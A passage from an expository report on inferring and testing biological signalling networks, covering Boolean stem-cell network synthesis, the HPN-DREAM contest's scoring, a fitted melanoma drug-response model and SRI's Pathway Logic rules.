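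Dunn, Li and colleagues (2018) followed up on the same cells in *A common molecular logic determines embryonic stem cell self‐renewal and reprogramming*. They added more data on gene activity and counted an interaction as possible only if the correlation was at least 0.832. About 100,000 networks fit the experiments on self-renewal. The researchers then asked whether these networks could also account for resetting, in which cells from a slightly later embryo return to the naïve state. They wrote six further constraints, and the existing set of networks met all of them. One was that LIF and the two inhibitors cannot reset a cell in which none of the naïve factors is active at the start. Another was that they can if Oct4, Sox2 and Sall4 are already on.

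As a control, Dunn and colleagues generated 10,000 random models with the same number of components and possible interactions, and none met all the constraints. The constraints are therefore hard to meet by chance, but testing another network that a biologist found plausible would have been a better comparison.

### Predictions from networks that agree

The group then tested the networks on experiments that it had not used as constraints. Some of the results were:

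| Experiment on resetting | Predictions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Force one gene on and compare with untreated controls | 11 | 7 right |
| Compare genes in pairs: which speeds up resetting more? | 37 of 55 possible pairs | 22 right, 9 wrong, 6 unclear |
| Force two genes on together | 7 | 6 right |
| Reduce the activity of one gene: can cells still reset? | 9 | 6 right |

The surviving networks gave different results for the 18 pairs without a prediction. Of the study's 124 predictions, 96 (77.4%) were correct. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have got roughly half of those right. The networks did clearly better than guessing, but they were far from reliable.

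The networks implied that stem cells can't return to the naïve state without the factor Klf2, and experiments with cells lacking the gene confirmed this. The result was surprising because cells already in that state can do without Klf2. The networks also implied that returning to the naïve state requires the related factor Klf4, but this was wrong.

In some cases, the surviving networks all produce the same outcome by the same mechanism. In a later version of the set, Stat3 activates Tfcp2l1 in every network, and one activator is enough to switch Tfcp2l1 on, while Esrrb needs all three of its activators (Nanog, Sall4 and Tfcp2l1). Since LIF switches on Stat3 almost immediately, Tfcp2l1 should come on early and Esrrb late. In the cells, Tfcp2l1 rose after eight hours and Esrrb only after about two days. This mechanism explains the delay whichever surviving network is correct, provided that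 one of them is.

The unanimity rule also makes a wrong prediction more informative. A prediction holds in every surviving network, so if the experiment contradicts it, all of those networks are wrong on that point. If the true network had been among the 100,000, and the measurements and the on/off simplification had caused no errors, every prediction would have been right. The 28 failures therefore show that at least one of these conditions did not hold, perhaps because of a missing link, a missing gene, noisy data, or a gene whose intermediate level matters. Yordanov and colleagues acknowledge that a measurement noisy enough to put a gene in the wrong state could affect the result, because the method requires an exact match.

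The clearest failure was Sall4. The networks implied that forcing it on would speed up resetting more than almost any other factor, but in the laboratory it was the least effective of those tested. When Dunn and colleagues added this result as a constraint, no network in the existing set fitted. They lowered the correlation threshold, which let in more possible interactions, until some networks fitted again at 0.782. After the failures over Klf4 and Tfcp2l1, they lowered it to 0.717. The smallest network that accounts for all the results now has 32 interactions, twice as many as in 2014. This counts against reading the smallest network as the real one, since it was only the simplest that fitted the experiments done so far.

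The final set of networks scored best on every batch of tests, but it was built after them. Dunn and colleagues did not count an imposed constraint as a prediction, but they had used the failures to choose the threshold. A fairer test used fibroblasts, connective-tissue cells that researchers can turn into stem cells by artificially switching on certain factors. With no further constraints, the final networks gave the right outcome for seven combinations of factors from the literature.

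### Interactions and genes missing from the list

The solver considers every network that the modeller's list allows, and no others. In the kinase example, suppose that A also acts through a fourth kinase, D, which nobody listed. The solver could not find D, however much computing it did, and blocking B and C could leave E on even though every surviving model predicted that it would be off.

Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) for RE:IN warns that leaving an interaction out is as strong an assumption as marking it as definite. A modeller can avoid that assumption by marking every interaction between the chosen components as possible, but more networks then fit the experiments, they give conflicting results more often, and the method makes fewer predictions.

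The method can sometimes show that a model is missing something. A published model of blood-cell development had the gene GATA-2 off in one cell type, but experiments had found it highly active there. When Yordanov and colleagues corrected this, no network fitted. Making all the original interactions optional allowed some networks to fit, but only by dropping two interactions that experiments supported. When they instead kept all the original interactions and allowed new ones, adding any one of 12 candidates was enough. Other researchers had already reported evidence consistent with at least three of these. But a contradiction doesn't identify what is missing, and the search for a fix still covers only the genes already in the model.

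Later work has found important stem cell factors that the model lacks. In the 2018 study, reducing Esrrb had little effect on cells already in the naïve state. *The combined action of Esrrb and Nr5a2 is essential for murine naïve pluripotency* (Festuccia, Owens and colleagues, 2021) found that Esrrb and a second factor, Nr5a2, are together about as important as Oct4 and Sox2, and that the network collapses without the pair. No surviving network could have predicted this, because Nr5a2 is not in the model. *The transcription factor GABPA is a master regulator of naive pluripotency* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identified GABPA as another factor missing from the model.

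The choice of components also affects which interactions look certain. In *Construction and Validation of a Regulatory Network for Pluripotency and Self-Renewal*, Xu, Ang and colleagues (2014) built a 30-component on/off model of the same cells. Four networks they learned from the data shared only 13 interactions.

A required interaction may be indirect. Suppose the modeller had listed only A and E, with one possible link between them. That link would appear in every surviving model, even though A affects E only through B or C. "Required" means that the listed components can't reproduce the experiments without the link, which may stand for a chain of unlisted steps. To find out whether the links in their final set were physical, Dunn and colleagues compared the interactions that the constraints require or forbid with data on where each factor binds to DNA in stem cells. The data supported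 90.91% of them. This is good independent evidence that many of the links are direct, but it doesn't prove that any particular one is, since a protein can bind near a gene without controlling it.

### Is the set a measure of ignorance?

Dunn described the 2014 result to Knies as "a possible program", which is close to what Craver means by a how-possibly model. The paper makes the stronger claim that a relatively simple process of molecular computation explains the identity of these cells, with no need for a vast web of interactions. The evidence shows that a small network is enough to reproduce the behaviour the researchers encoded, but not that the cell uses one so small. The published yeast network, for example, has Cdc20 activating Sic1 both directly and through Swi5. The smallest networks show that the model does not need both routes, but a real cell may still have both.

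Yordanov and colleagues also speculate that the set of networks may reflect real differences between cells. Many genes have overlapping functions, so different cells might run different versions of the program and still behave alike, in which case no single surviving network would be the right one. The constraints cannot support this idea, because the set would look the same if every cell ran one network that nobody had yet identified. Blocking a link that only some versions need could help test it. If the versions differ between cells, this should disturb only some cells in a uniform population, though random variation between cells could produce a similar pattern.

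Other groups have continued to work on listing networks. *Synthesis of Boolean Networks from Biological Dynamical Constraints using Answer-Set Programming* (2019) uses a different kind of solver and aims to list every network that fits, without duplicates. It also accepts observations that cover only some of the genes. *SMT with Uninterpreted Functions and Monotonicity Constraints in Systems Biology* (2026) uses the same kind of solver as RE:IN. An uninterpreted function is one whose values the solver chooses, and a monotonicity constraint makes a regulator push its target in one direction only. Together they could allow any update rule that respects the signs of the interactions, instead of a fixed menu of 20, but the modeller would still have to choose the genes.

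## The HPN-DREAM contest in inferring signalling networks

Dunn and colleagues built their networks and also chose the experiments that tested them, whereas in a contest different people do these two jobs. The organisers keep some measurements secret and score many teams' predictions by the same rule. Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critical assessment in the age of AI*, trace the rise of this format in biology to CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. CASP tests predictions against structures that experimenters have just solved and can keep secret for a while.

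DREAM (Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods) brought the contest format to biological networks. The project began in 2006 and ran its first network contests in 2007, according to *From PhysioNet to foundation models*. Sage Bionetworks' *DREAMChallenges* reports over 60 public contests since then and a community of more than 30,000 participants. In February 2026, DREAM, CASP and three other organisations formed a benchmarking consortium, announced in Conscience's *Introducing BEACON* (2026).

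Experimenters can determine a protein's shape, but nobody knows the complete signalling network of a cancer cell, so the organisers of a network contest have no correct answer to score entries against. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* reports an objection from DREAM's second conference that teams should predict only what someone can measure, because a "known" network is itself a model. The organisers accepted part of this but kept their network contests, since biologists were still funding and publishing methods for inferring networks. They sometimes used data simulated from equations, which gave them a known network but made the data less realistic. *Toward better benchmarking* describes another solution, using a system's responses to drugs and other perturbations as a proxy for its network. The HPN-DREAM contest of 2013 used both approaches.

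### Data and tasks

The Heritage Provider Network (HPN) sponsored the contest, which Hill, Heiser and colleagues (2016) describe in *Inferring causal molecular networks*. The experimenters grew four breast cancer cell lines (BT20, BT549, MCF7 and UACC812) that represent major subtypes of the disease. They starved the cells of serum for 24 hours, treated them with an inhibitor or a control solution for two hours, and then added one of eight stimuli, such as insulin or the growth factor EGF. Over the next four hours, they used antibodies to measure about 45 phosphoproteins (proteins with phosphate groups attached) at seven time points. The four cell lines and eight stimuli make 32 combinations, or contexts, each of which may have its own signalling network.

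Teams received the time courses for the control, for an inhibitor of the receptor FGFR, for an inhibitor of the kinase AKT and, in most contexts, for AKT and MEK inhibitors together. The organisers held back the time courses for an inhibitor of mTOR, a kinase that helps to control cell growth. There were four main tasks:

| Task | What teams submitted | What the organisers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
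| Network, laboratory data | One network for each of the 32 contexts | The proteins that changed under the mTOR inhibitor |
| Network, simulated data | One network of 20 components | The true network, link by link |
| Forecast, laboratory data | Time courses under inhibitors absent from the training data | The measured time courses under the mTOR inhibitor |
| Forecast, simulated data | Time courses with each component inhibited in turn | The simulated time courses |

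In the submitted networks, a link from X to Y meant that inhibiting X can change the level of Y without acting through any other measured protein, though unmeasured proteins could lie in between. Teams gave every possible link a confidence between 0 and 1 and did not have to state whether it was activating or inhibitory. *Inferring signaling pathways with probabilistic programming*, a later study of the same data, reports about four time courses of seven points each per context. Teams therefore had only roughly 28 measurements of each protein per context from which to judge 45 × 44 = 1,980 possible links.

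During the contest, the organisers also did not tell teams how they would score the networks or which inhibitor they would use in the test. The forecasting task asked for predictions under five inhibitors, but Hill and colleagues scored only those for mTOR. They included the other four to hide which one they would score.

### A score without a known network

For each context, the organisers compared every protein's level under the mTOR inhibitor with its level in control cells. A protein counted as changed if the difference passed a statistical test and was larger than the usual variation between repeated measurements. They treated the changed proteins as downstream of mTOR in that context, whether directly, through other proteins or through feedback. They checked whether each submitted network placed the same proteins downstream of mTOR.

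To see how the score works, suppose the hidden inhibitor blocks kinase A and the laboratory measures five other proteins, B to F. Only B, C and E change. One team has submitted a network with these links and confidences: A→B (0.9), B→E (0.8), A→D (0.6), A→C (0.4) and D→F (0.3). The organisers set a cut-off, keep only the links with a higher confidence, and list every protein downstream of A in the remaining network. They then lower the cut-off and repeat.

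| Cut-off | Proteins downstream of A | Changed proteins included (of 3) | Unchanged proteins included (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | B | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | B, E | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | B, E, D | 2 | 1 |
| 0.35 | B, E, D, C | 3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | B, E, D, C, F | 3 | 2 |

At a cut-off of 0.7, E counts as downstream of A because B connects them, even though the network has no direct link between A and E.

Plotting the share of changed proteins included against the share of unchanged ones included gives a curve, and the score is the area under it, known as the AUROC. In this example the curve has a height of 2/3 over the first half of the horizontal axis and 1 over the second half, so the area is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1 = 5/6, or 0.83. The score is also the fraction of pairs of one changed and one unchanged protein in which the changed protein enters the list first. Here that is five of the six pairs, all except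 C and D. A network that lists all the changed proteins first scores 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

### What prior knowledge added

Seventy-four teams submitted more than 2,000 networks in total for the laboratory data. Hill and colleagues scored 100,000 random networks to find out what scores to expect by chance. On average, only about 12 of the 74 teams did significantly better than chance in each context. No team did so in two of the contexts, so the organisers dropped those two and ranked the teams by their average position in the other 30.

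Hill and colleagues conclude that inferring causal networks may be feasible in complex mammalian cells, and explain that by "feasible" they mean significantly better than chance. That is a modest standard, and most teams missed it in most contexts. The best ones cleared it comfortably, though, and so did several ways of pooling networks:

| Network | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Best single team | 0.78 |
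| Average of the teams' networks | 0.80 |
| Average of a random quarter of the teams' networks | 0.72 |
| Average of ten prior networks, which summarise existing knowledge | 0.79 |
| Best mixture of two methods and the averaged prior networks | 0.82 |

The last figure probably overstates performance a little, because Hill and colleagues chose the mixture's proportions using the test data and had no further data to check it on.

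Eighteen teams are known to have used existing biological knowledge, and 18 are known not to have used it. The teams that used it scored higher on average (P = 0.032), but the scores overlapped a great deal. Mean scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.78 for teams that used it and from 0.49 to 0.71 for teams that did not.

The team in second place did not use the contest's measurements. As Hill and colleagues describe in their supplement, it took 263 pathways from a public database, Pathway Commons, and measured how close two proteins were by simulating heat spreading between them through each pathway. The more heat two proteins exchanged, the higher the team's confidence in a link between them. The team submitted the same network for all 32 contexts. It also treated every link in the database as running both ways, so its confidence that X acts on Y always equalled its confidence that Y acts on X.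 Its score therefore came from knowing which proteins are close to mTOR, without any information about the direction of influence. The team came second despite a programming error that, when two proteins appeared together in several pathways, kept only the value from the last pathway processed.

The winning team averaged this same network with its own analysis of the measurements. The team tried to predict each protein's level from the levels of the others at earlier and later times, and used the order in time to decide which protein acted on which. Another submission combined the same prior network with a different analysis and came 43rd, so a team with good prior knowledge could still do badly if it used the data poorly. The winners saw the success of the prior network on its own as confirmation that the contest "recapitulates known biology".

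Hill and colleagues take this result to mean that much is already known about signalling in cancer cells and that cancer does not entirely rewire it. The result also suggests that a high score is weak evidence that a method can discover a network from data. In individual contexts, the averaged prior networks scored particularly well for MCF7 cells and less well for BT549, and the teams' combined networks improved most on the prior networks where those had done badly. The measurements therefore seem to have been most useful in cells that depart from the textbook account.

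The ranking was only fairly stable. When the organisers repeatedly discarded a random half of the proteins, the winning team stayed ahead of the second-placed team in 76% of trials, just above their 75% threshold for a robust lead. Teams also received weekly feedback for three months, which gave them a chance to tune their methods to the hidden data. Other DREAM contests have used a second hidden data set for the final scores, but HPN-DREAM had too few inhibitors for that.

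### Scores against a known network

The simulated data came from a published set of equations for the ErbB pathway, which carries signals from EGF and related molecules. The data covered 20 components, three of them dummies with no connection to the rest. The organisers removed the components' names so that teams could not look up the network. Because the organisers knew the true network, they could score the links directly, checking whether teams gave higher confidence to links that exist than to links that do not. This test is harder than the one on the laboratory data, because a team gets no credit for finding that X affects Y if it has the intermediate steps wrong.

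Sixty-five teams took part, and 14 did significantly better than chance. An average of the teams' networks scored 0.67, enough for a place in the top five. The best method, FunChisq, used no biological knowledge and tested whether the level of one protein was a function of the level of another. It also ranked highly on the laboratory data, making it the most consistent method across both kinds of data. Adding FunChisq to the averaged prior networks raised their score on the laboratory data, but adding the winning team's analysis did not.

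Scores on the two network tasks were only weakly related across the 52 teams compared, with a correlation of 0.35. One score therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. This is probably because prior knowledge helped on the laboratory data but was useless when the components had no names. Among the 18 teams that had not used prior knowledge, the correlation was 0.68, or about 46% of the variation. When Hill and colleagues left out teams that had used a different method for each task, the correlations changed only slightly, to 0.40 and 0.67.

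The higher correlation is the study's best evidence that scoring against an unseen inhibitor measures something about the network. Methods that recovered more of the true links in the simulation also tended to be better at identifying what lies downstream of mTOR in real cells. But this evidence is indirect and comes from a small group of teams, and Hill and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical relation between their score and the true network still needs work.

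### Forecasts that ignored the drug

The organisers scored the forecasting task by root-mean-square error, an ordinary measure of concordance. This is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and measured levels. They calculated it separately for each protein in each cell line, using 56 values from seven time points and eight stimuli.

The top-ranked team first tried three models that represented the network of influences between proteins. It tested them by leaving out one inhibitor at a time, fitting the models to the rest and predicting the missing data. The mean squared errors were 29.4, 28.9 and 5.1. The team then averaged each protein's level across all the training inhibitors for the same cell line, stimulus and time, and the error fell to 1.5. This method makes the same prediction whichever protein a new drug blocks. The second-place team also used averages.

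The winning team inferred that inhibitors have only minor effects on the network, but the way forecasts were scored could also explain their result. In the typical context, about 1.7 proteins stayed the same under the mTOR inhibitor for every one that changed, so a forecast that ignores the drug is roughly right for most proteins. Hill and colleagues found that the top five teams' forecasts were worst for the proteins that changed most under the drug. They suggest that a future contest should concentrate on the proteins that respond.

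Forecasting and inferring networks are sometimes related. On the simulated data, the best forecasts came from a team whose model used the networks it had inferred in the other task. On the laboratory data, however, a team could win on concordance without a mechanistic model.

### Interventions, paths and reasons

Scoring by an unseen inhibitor is still a form of concordance, but a team has to predict which proteins will respond to the drug. Under the network score, a link between two proteins that merely rise and fall together counts against the team if it leads from the drug's target to a protein that does not respond. This excludes some models that fit the undisturbed system perfectly.

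How much it excludes depends on which protein the drug blocks. In the drug example from the beginning of this report, suppose A phosphorylates both B and C, and only B acts on E. One team submits the correct links, A→B, A→C and B→E. Another submits A→B, A→C and C→E. If the hidden drug blocks A, then B, C and E all change. Both networks place exactly these three proteins downstream of A, so both score 1. If the hidden drug blocks B instead, only E changes. The first network still scores 1, but the second has nothing downstream of B, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

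HPN-DREAM had one hidden inhibitor, so it could not make this second comparison. Links that a network did not place downstream of mTOR had no effect on its score, so a team could have had the whole route from the cell's surface to mTOR wrong without losing points. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that other inhibitors might have changed the ranking. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* (Hill, Nesser and colleagues, 2017), which published the cell-line data, used the inhibitors in turn as the test. A live contest could not do so, because the organisers had to fix the training and test data at the start.

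The score also ignored whether a protein went up or down, so a network could get a perfect score without distinguishing activation from inhibition. Like the test that blocks B, it needed a selective drug. Hill and colleagues cite data suggesting that the mTOR inhibitor is reasonably specific, and add that prior networks probably would not have scored well if it were very unspecific.

Teams gave a confidence for each link but did not have to say what experiment or database entry supported it. The second-placed network took its links from curated pathways, but the final number for a pair of proteins did not show which pathway it came from, so someone who doubted a link could not have checked it from the submission. In the terms of this report, the network had no provenance. The contest also did not test the explanatory path from mTOR to a changed protein. MITRE, which evaluated the Big Mechanism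 programme, decided not to rely on scoring of this kind.

Checking the links one by one would address the missing steps, but it requires a reliable list of real links. Garrido-Rodriguez, Potel and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EGF signaling pathway inference using phosphoproteomics and kinase-substrate interactions*, tried this for the response to EGF, one of the most thoroughly studied pathways in biology. They measured tens of thousands of phosphorylation sites, compared with about 45 phosphoproteins in HPN-DREAM. Even for this pathway, they found no universally accepted version to check against, since the main databases disagree. They used three reference sets instead: 23 interactions from one curated database, a set from experiments that raised the level of one protein at a time, and a set of kinase pairs whose phosphorylation rose and fell together.

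As in 2016, prior knowledge mattered most. Methods that started from interactions in the published literature recovered 10 to 14 of the 23 curated interactions, while those that started from computer predictions or test-tube screens rarely recovered more than four. This comparison is partly circular, because the curated database itself draws on the literature. The measurements contributed little, since data from cells that had received a different signal produced almost as much overlap with the EGF reference sets as data from cells that had received EGF. The largest overlap with any reference set was 31 interactions, about 12% of the possible total. Garrido-Rodriguez and colleagues see the remainder as many interactions still to explore. Some may be real and undiscovered, but others may be wrong, and comparing them with an incomplete list cannot show which.

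## Two models of the same melanoma drug responses

The organisers of HPN-DREAM asked teams for networks and forecasts, but not to explain why any particular protein had changed. Two groups took on prediction and explanation separately, using the same measurements of melanoma cells. One fitted a network to the data to find drug combinations worth trying. The other, part of DARPA's Big Mechanism programme, used an existing model of cell signalling to explain the measured changes. The programme's evaluators scored several teams on twenty results from these data.

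### Twelve drugs, alone and in pairs

In *Perturbation biology nominates upstream–downstream drug combinations in RAF inhibitor resistant melanoma cells*, Korkut, Wang and colleagues (2015) studied SkMel-133, a melanoma cell line with a mutation that keeps the kinase BRAF permanently active. About half of melanomas have this mutation. BRAF activates MEK, MEK activates ERK, and ERK drives the cell to grow and divide. Drugs that block BRAF, called RAF inhibitors, often work well at first, but resistance emerges after about seven months. SkMel-133 is already resistant and has also lost PTEN, a gene that normally restrains a second growth pathway through the kinases PI3K and AKT.

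The researchers treated the cells with 12 drugs, each aimed at a particular protein. They gave the drugs in pairs and singly, which made 89 conditions. In the pairs, they used each drug at a dose that lowered the activity of its presumed target, or of something downstream, by 40%. They tested single drugs at that dose and at twice that dose.

After 24 hours, the researchers used antibodies to measure 138 quantities: the total levels of 88 proteins and the levels of 50 phosphorylated forms. They also measured five features of the cells' behaviour. One was viability, a measure of how many cells were still alive after 72 hours. The other four described the cell cycle, including the share of cells in G1, the stage before a cell copies its DNA, which it must leave in order to divide.

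### A network fitted to the data

Korkut and colleagues' model has 99 nodes. Of these, 82 are proteins or phosphorylated forms that responded clearly to at least one treatment, five are the features of behaviour, and 12 are "activity nodes" on which the drugs act. The value *x*ᵢ of a node is its change from untreated cells on a logarithmic scale, where −1 means half the normal level and +1 means double. Each value changes over time according to the equation:

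d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = εᵢ tanh(Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ) − αᵢ *x*ᵢ

*w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from node *j* to node *i*, positive if the link activates and negative if it inhibits. *u*ᵢ is the direct effect of a drug on node *i*. The function tanh is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at −1 and +1, which limits the effect of strong inputs, and εᵢ sets the size of that limit. The last term pulls the node back towards its normal level. To predict a treatment, the researchers set *u* for the drugs and run the equations until the values stop changing.

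To fit the model, they looked for link strengths that made the following cost small:

cost = β × (sum of squared errors) + λ × (number of links) − κ × (number of links that agree with databases)

Each strength could take one of 11 values between −1 and 1. The first term favours networks that reproduce the measurements, the second favours networks with few links, and the third favours links supported by prior knowledge. A program called PERA searched two pathway databases and found 154 interactions among the measured proteins. The researchers set β to 2 and both λ and κ to 5, so the bonus cancels the penalty for a link between proteins that the databases support. An unsupported link improves the total score only if it lowers the sum of squared errors by more than 2.5.

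With 100 nodes, there are about 2 to the power 10,000 possible networks even if links are only present or absent, far too many to try. Korkut and colleagues instead used an algorithm called belief propagation, which gives each possible link a probability for each of its 11 possible strengths. The algorithm repeatedly updates one link's probabilities using the data and the current probabilities for the other links, until they settle. To build a single network, the researchers drew a strength for one link, fixed it, updated the rest and drew again. They built 4,000 networks this way and averaged their predictions. Averaging gives a prediction even when the networks disagree, whereas Dunn and colleagues made no prediction where their stem-cell networks disagreed.

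The algorithm could leave out the databases' interactions despite the bonus. The average network has 202 links, of which 89 are among the 154 database interactions and 113 came from the measurements. When the researchers replaced the 154 interactions with random ones, the algorithm rejected significantly more.

In the cross-validation, the researchers withheld every pair that contained a given drug, fitted the networks to the other 78 conditions and predicted the missing 11. Using prior knowledge raised the correlation between predicted and measured changes from 0.72 to 0.84 for the RAF inhibitor and from 0.71 to 0.81 for the AKT inhibitor. In their replies to the journal's reviewers, Korkut and colleagues reported correlations as high as 0.88 for other drugs, but only about 0.70 for the inhibitor of CDK4, a kinase that helps cells leave G1. They blamed the low correlation on the drug's toxicity,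 which left few living cells to measure.

The training data still included each withheld drug on its own, as well as its partners in other pairs. The test therefore shows that the networks can combine effects learned in training, which is useful for choosing drug pairs. Predicting the response to a drug absent from the training data would be harder.

### The c-Myc prediction and its test

Korkut and colleagues then simulated more than 70,000 pairs of perturbations at different strengths, including many for which no drug exists. In the simulations, lowering c-Myc, a protein that switches on genes for cell division, together with BRAF or MEK gave a particularly strong arrest in G1. None of the 12 drugs targeted c-Myc or its direct regulators, so the prediction concerned a kind of perturbation absent from the data.

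To test it, the researchers used JQ1, which lowers c-Myc by blocking BRD4, a protein that helps to switch on the c-Myc gene. After 24 hours, the share of cells in G1 was:

| Treatment | Alone | With JQ1 |
|---|---|---|
| No other drug | 39% | 51% |
| RAF inhibitor | 46% | 84% |
| MEK inhibitor | 88% | 92% |

If the effects of JQ1 and the RAF inhibitor had merely added up, about 58% of the cells would have been in G1. The combination of JQ1 with the MEK inhibitor is less informative, because the MEK inhibitor alone stopped most of the cells. The viability results were similar. Halving viability took more than 1,000 nanomolar of the RAF inhibitor alone, but only 120 nanomolar with JQ1.

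This is a real but limited success for the model. In the reviews that eLife published with the paper, one reviewer asked why Korkut and colleagues had chosen c-Myc, since other new targets also had large predicted effects. They replied that it ranked high, that the predicted synergy was substantial and that existing drugs could reach it. These are sensible reasons, but one test of a promising candidate does not show how often the model's predictions are correct. In *Perturbation Biology*, Molinelli, Korkut and colleagues (2013) fitted an earlier version to the same cell line without prior knowledge. That version also had one success in the laboratory, with the protein PLK1.

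The experiment also leaves the mechanism uncertain, because it showed that c-Myc fell and that the cells stopped in G1, but not that the fall in c-Myc caused the arrest. BRD4 acts on other genes besides c-Myc, so JQ1 could have stopped the cells through one of those. Restoring c-Myc in cells treated with JQ1 would test this directly, since the arrest should weaken if the loss of c-Myc caused it.

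### Why a fitted link need not be physical

Korkut and colleagues warn that the links in their networks do not necessarily represent physical interactions. For example, one of the stronger links runs from the protein SMAD3 to cell viability, which is not a molecule. Other links match known biochemistry. More than 99% of the networks include a link from phosphorylated MEK to phosphorylated ERK, and MEK phosphorylates ERK.

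One reason for the mismatch is that, as in the stem-cell networks, a link can stand for steps through proteins outside the model. Suppose again that A acts on B and B acts on E, and that nobody measured B. Set ε and α to 1, give both links a strength of 0.8, and let a drug push A with *u* = −1. A then settles at tanh(−1), or −0.76, B at tanh(0.8 × −0.76), or −0.54, and E at tanh(0.8 × −0.54), or −0.41. A model with a direct link of strength 0.6 from A to E puts E at −0.43. On the logarithmic scale, both values mean that E loses about a quarter of its normal level. The direct link fits almost perfectly and would correctly predict how other drugs that act on A affect E, but a search for a place where A binds E would find nothing.

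The second reason is that 12 drugs can't determine a network of this size. Long, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal models and prediction in cell line perturbation experiments*, make this clear with a linear model of the same data:

*X* = *AX* + *BD*

*D* is the list of drug doses and *X* the list of 87 responses (82 proteins and five features of behaviour). The matrix *B* gives the direct effect of each drug on its targets, and *A*, the network, gives the effects of the responses on one another. Solving for *X* gives *X* = *RD*, where *R* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*B* is the total effect of each drug on each response. Measuring how the cells respond to the drugs gives *R*. To recover the network from *R*, a modeller has to find the strengths of 86 possible incoming links for each response from only 12 equations. Many networks therefore have exactly the same total effects, and the modeller chooses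 among them using the preference for few links and the bonus for database interactions.

Long and colleagues also found that modeling the network did little to improve prediction. They compared a plain linear regression, which estimates *R* directly and ignores how proteins affect one another, with CellBox (Yuan, 2021), a newer network model of these data. CellBox uses differential equations much like Korkut's and had predicted these data better than several other methods, including a belief propagation method.

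| Test | Regression | CellBox |
|---|---|---|
| Random 30% of conditions withheld | 0.947 | 0.926 |
| All conditions with one drug withheld, average over 12 drugs | 0.784 | 0.780 |

The second row is surprising because the regression had no data on the withheld drug and treated it as having no effect. It could still do well because most of the test conditions also contained a second drug that was in its training data. As in the HPN-DREAM forecasts, ignoring a drug reduced accuracy very little. Long and colleagues point out that the data set is small, and that larger ones with measurements at several time points may favour network models.

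Regression could not have identified c-Myc as a target, however, because it has coefficients only for the drugs, and none of them targets c-Myc. Simulating a perturbation of c-Myc requires estimates of how the proteins affect one another, even if many of the estimated links represent indirect effects through other proteins. The c-Myc result is therefore better evidence for Korkut's network than the correlations are.

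### Rules tied to recorded experiments

Carolyn Talcott and Merrill Knapp, of the research institute SRI International, began with a model that owed nothing to the melanoma measurements. Pathway Logic, which SRI has developed over about two decades, describes a cell as a collection of molecules, each in a certain state and place, and a set of rules for changing them. A rule gives a state before, a state after and the conditions for the change. Three of the rules form a chain:

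- The lipid PIP2 becomes PIP3 if PI3K is present.
- The kinase PDPK1 becomes active if PIP3 is present.
- AKT gains a phosphate at a particular site if active PDPK1 is present.

SRI's curators infer most rules from published experiments, which they record in a standard form called a datum. SRI's *PLEIADES* (2019) describes a datum in its simplest form as having four main fields: the protein measured, the kind of test, the treatment, and whether the measured quantity went up, went down or stayed the same. A datum also points to the figure in the paper that shows the result. SRI's *PLA Datums* counts more than 77,000 of these records. Each rule in the signalling model has an evidence page that lists its datums, as SRI's *STM8* describes, so someone who doubts that PDPK1 phosphorylates AKT can look up the experiments behind that rule. Korkut's 113 links from outside the databases have no such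 records, and their only support is that they helped the network to fit.

In 2017, Talcott and Knapp applied these rules to the melanoma data in *Explaining response to drugs using Pathway Logic*. They worked backwards from each measured change, collecting the rules that could produce it, then the rules that could meet the conditions of those rules, and so on. The chain back from phosphorylated AKT ends at PI3K, which no rule produces, so they assumed that the cells contain it. They also replaced normal BRAF with the mutant form and removed PTEN to match SkMel-133.

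The program then works forwards, applying every rule whose conditions the starting state meets, adding the products, and repeating until no new state appears. This gives the set of states that the untreated cell can reach. To model a drug, the researchers remove the state that it blocks and repeat the calculation. Any state that only the untreated cell can reach is a predicted effect of the drug, and the rules that led to it form the explanatory path.

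### Temsirolimus and the three principles

Reachability is yes-or-no, but the antibodies detect rises and falls. Talcott and Knapp used three principles to infer rises and falls from reachability, and the drug temsirolimus illustrates all three. Temsirolimus targets the kinase mTOR, which forms the complex mTORC1 with the proteins MLST8 and Raptor, and mTORC2 with MLST8, Rictor and SIN1. The drug inhibits mTORC1, and the model represents this by preventing that complex from forming.

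The first principle, blocked modification, is that a phosphorylated state's level should fall if the rules can no longer produce it. Without mTORC1, no rule can phosphorylate the kinase S6K1 at one of its main sites, and without active S6K1 the ribosomal protein RPS6 also loses phosphates.

The second is blocked degradation, which predicts a rise in IRS1. Cells destroy this protein after phosphorylation marks it for disposal, and that phosphorylation depends on mTORC1. When IRS1 can't be marked, it should accumulate.

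The third, blocked branch applies when two processes compete for the same parts. If mTOR and MLST8 can't go into mTORC1, more of them are free to form mTORC2. mTORC2 phosphorylates AKT, so phosphorylation of AKT and its targets should rise.

| Measured quantity | Principle | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorylated S6K1 and RPS6 | Blocked modification | fall | fall |
| Total IRS1 | Blocked degradation | rise | rise |
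| Phosphorylated AKT (two sites) and TSC2 | Blocked branch | rise | rise |
| 4EBP1 phosphorylated at site S65 | Blocked branch | rise | fall |
| Phosphorylated GSK3 | Blocked branch | rise | no change |

The last two rows contradict the model, in which AKT's increased activity should add phosphates to both proteins. Talcott and Knapp think the rules are most likely missing a condition, because either nobody has published the experiment that would reveal it or the curators have not yet recorded it. They also mention that AKT may have several kinds of activity, and that the antibodies measure phosphorylation, not activity itself.

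For 4EBP1, the condition might be active mTORC1. An AKT inhibitor in the same data set also lowered phosphorylation at S65, but blocking AKT shuts down mTORC1 as well, so that result fits a rule that requires AKT, mTORC1 or both. Temsirolimus blocks mTORC1 while raising AKT phosphorylation, and S65 phosphorylation still fell. If the rule also required active mTORC1, the phosphorylated state would be unreachable under either drug, as the measurements suggest. GSK3 needs a different explanation. AKT may have already phosphorylated most of it before the treatment, which a model without quantities can't represent.

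### How much the rules explained

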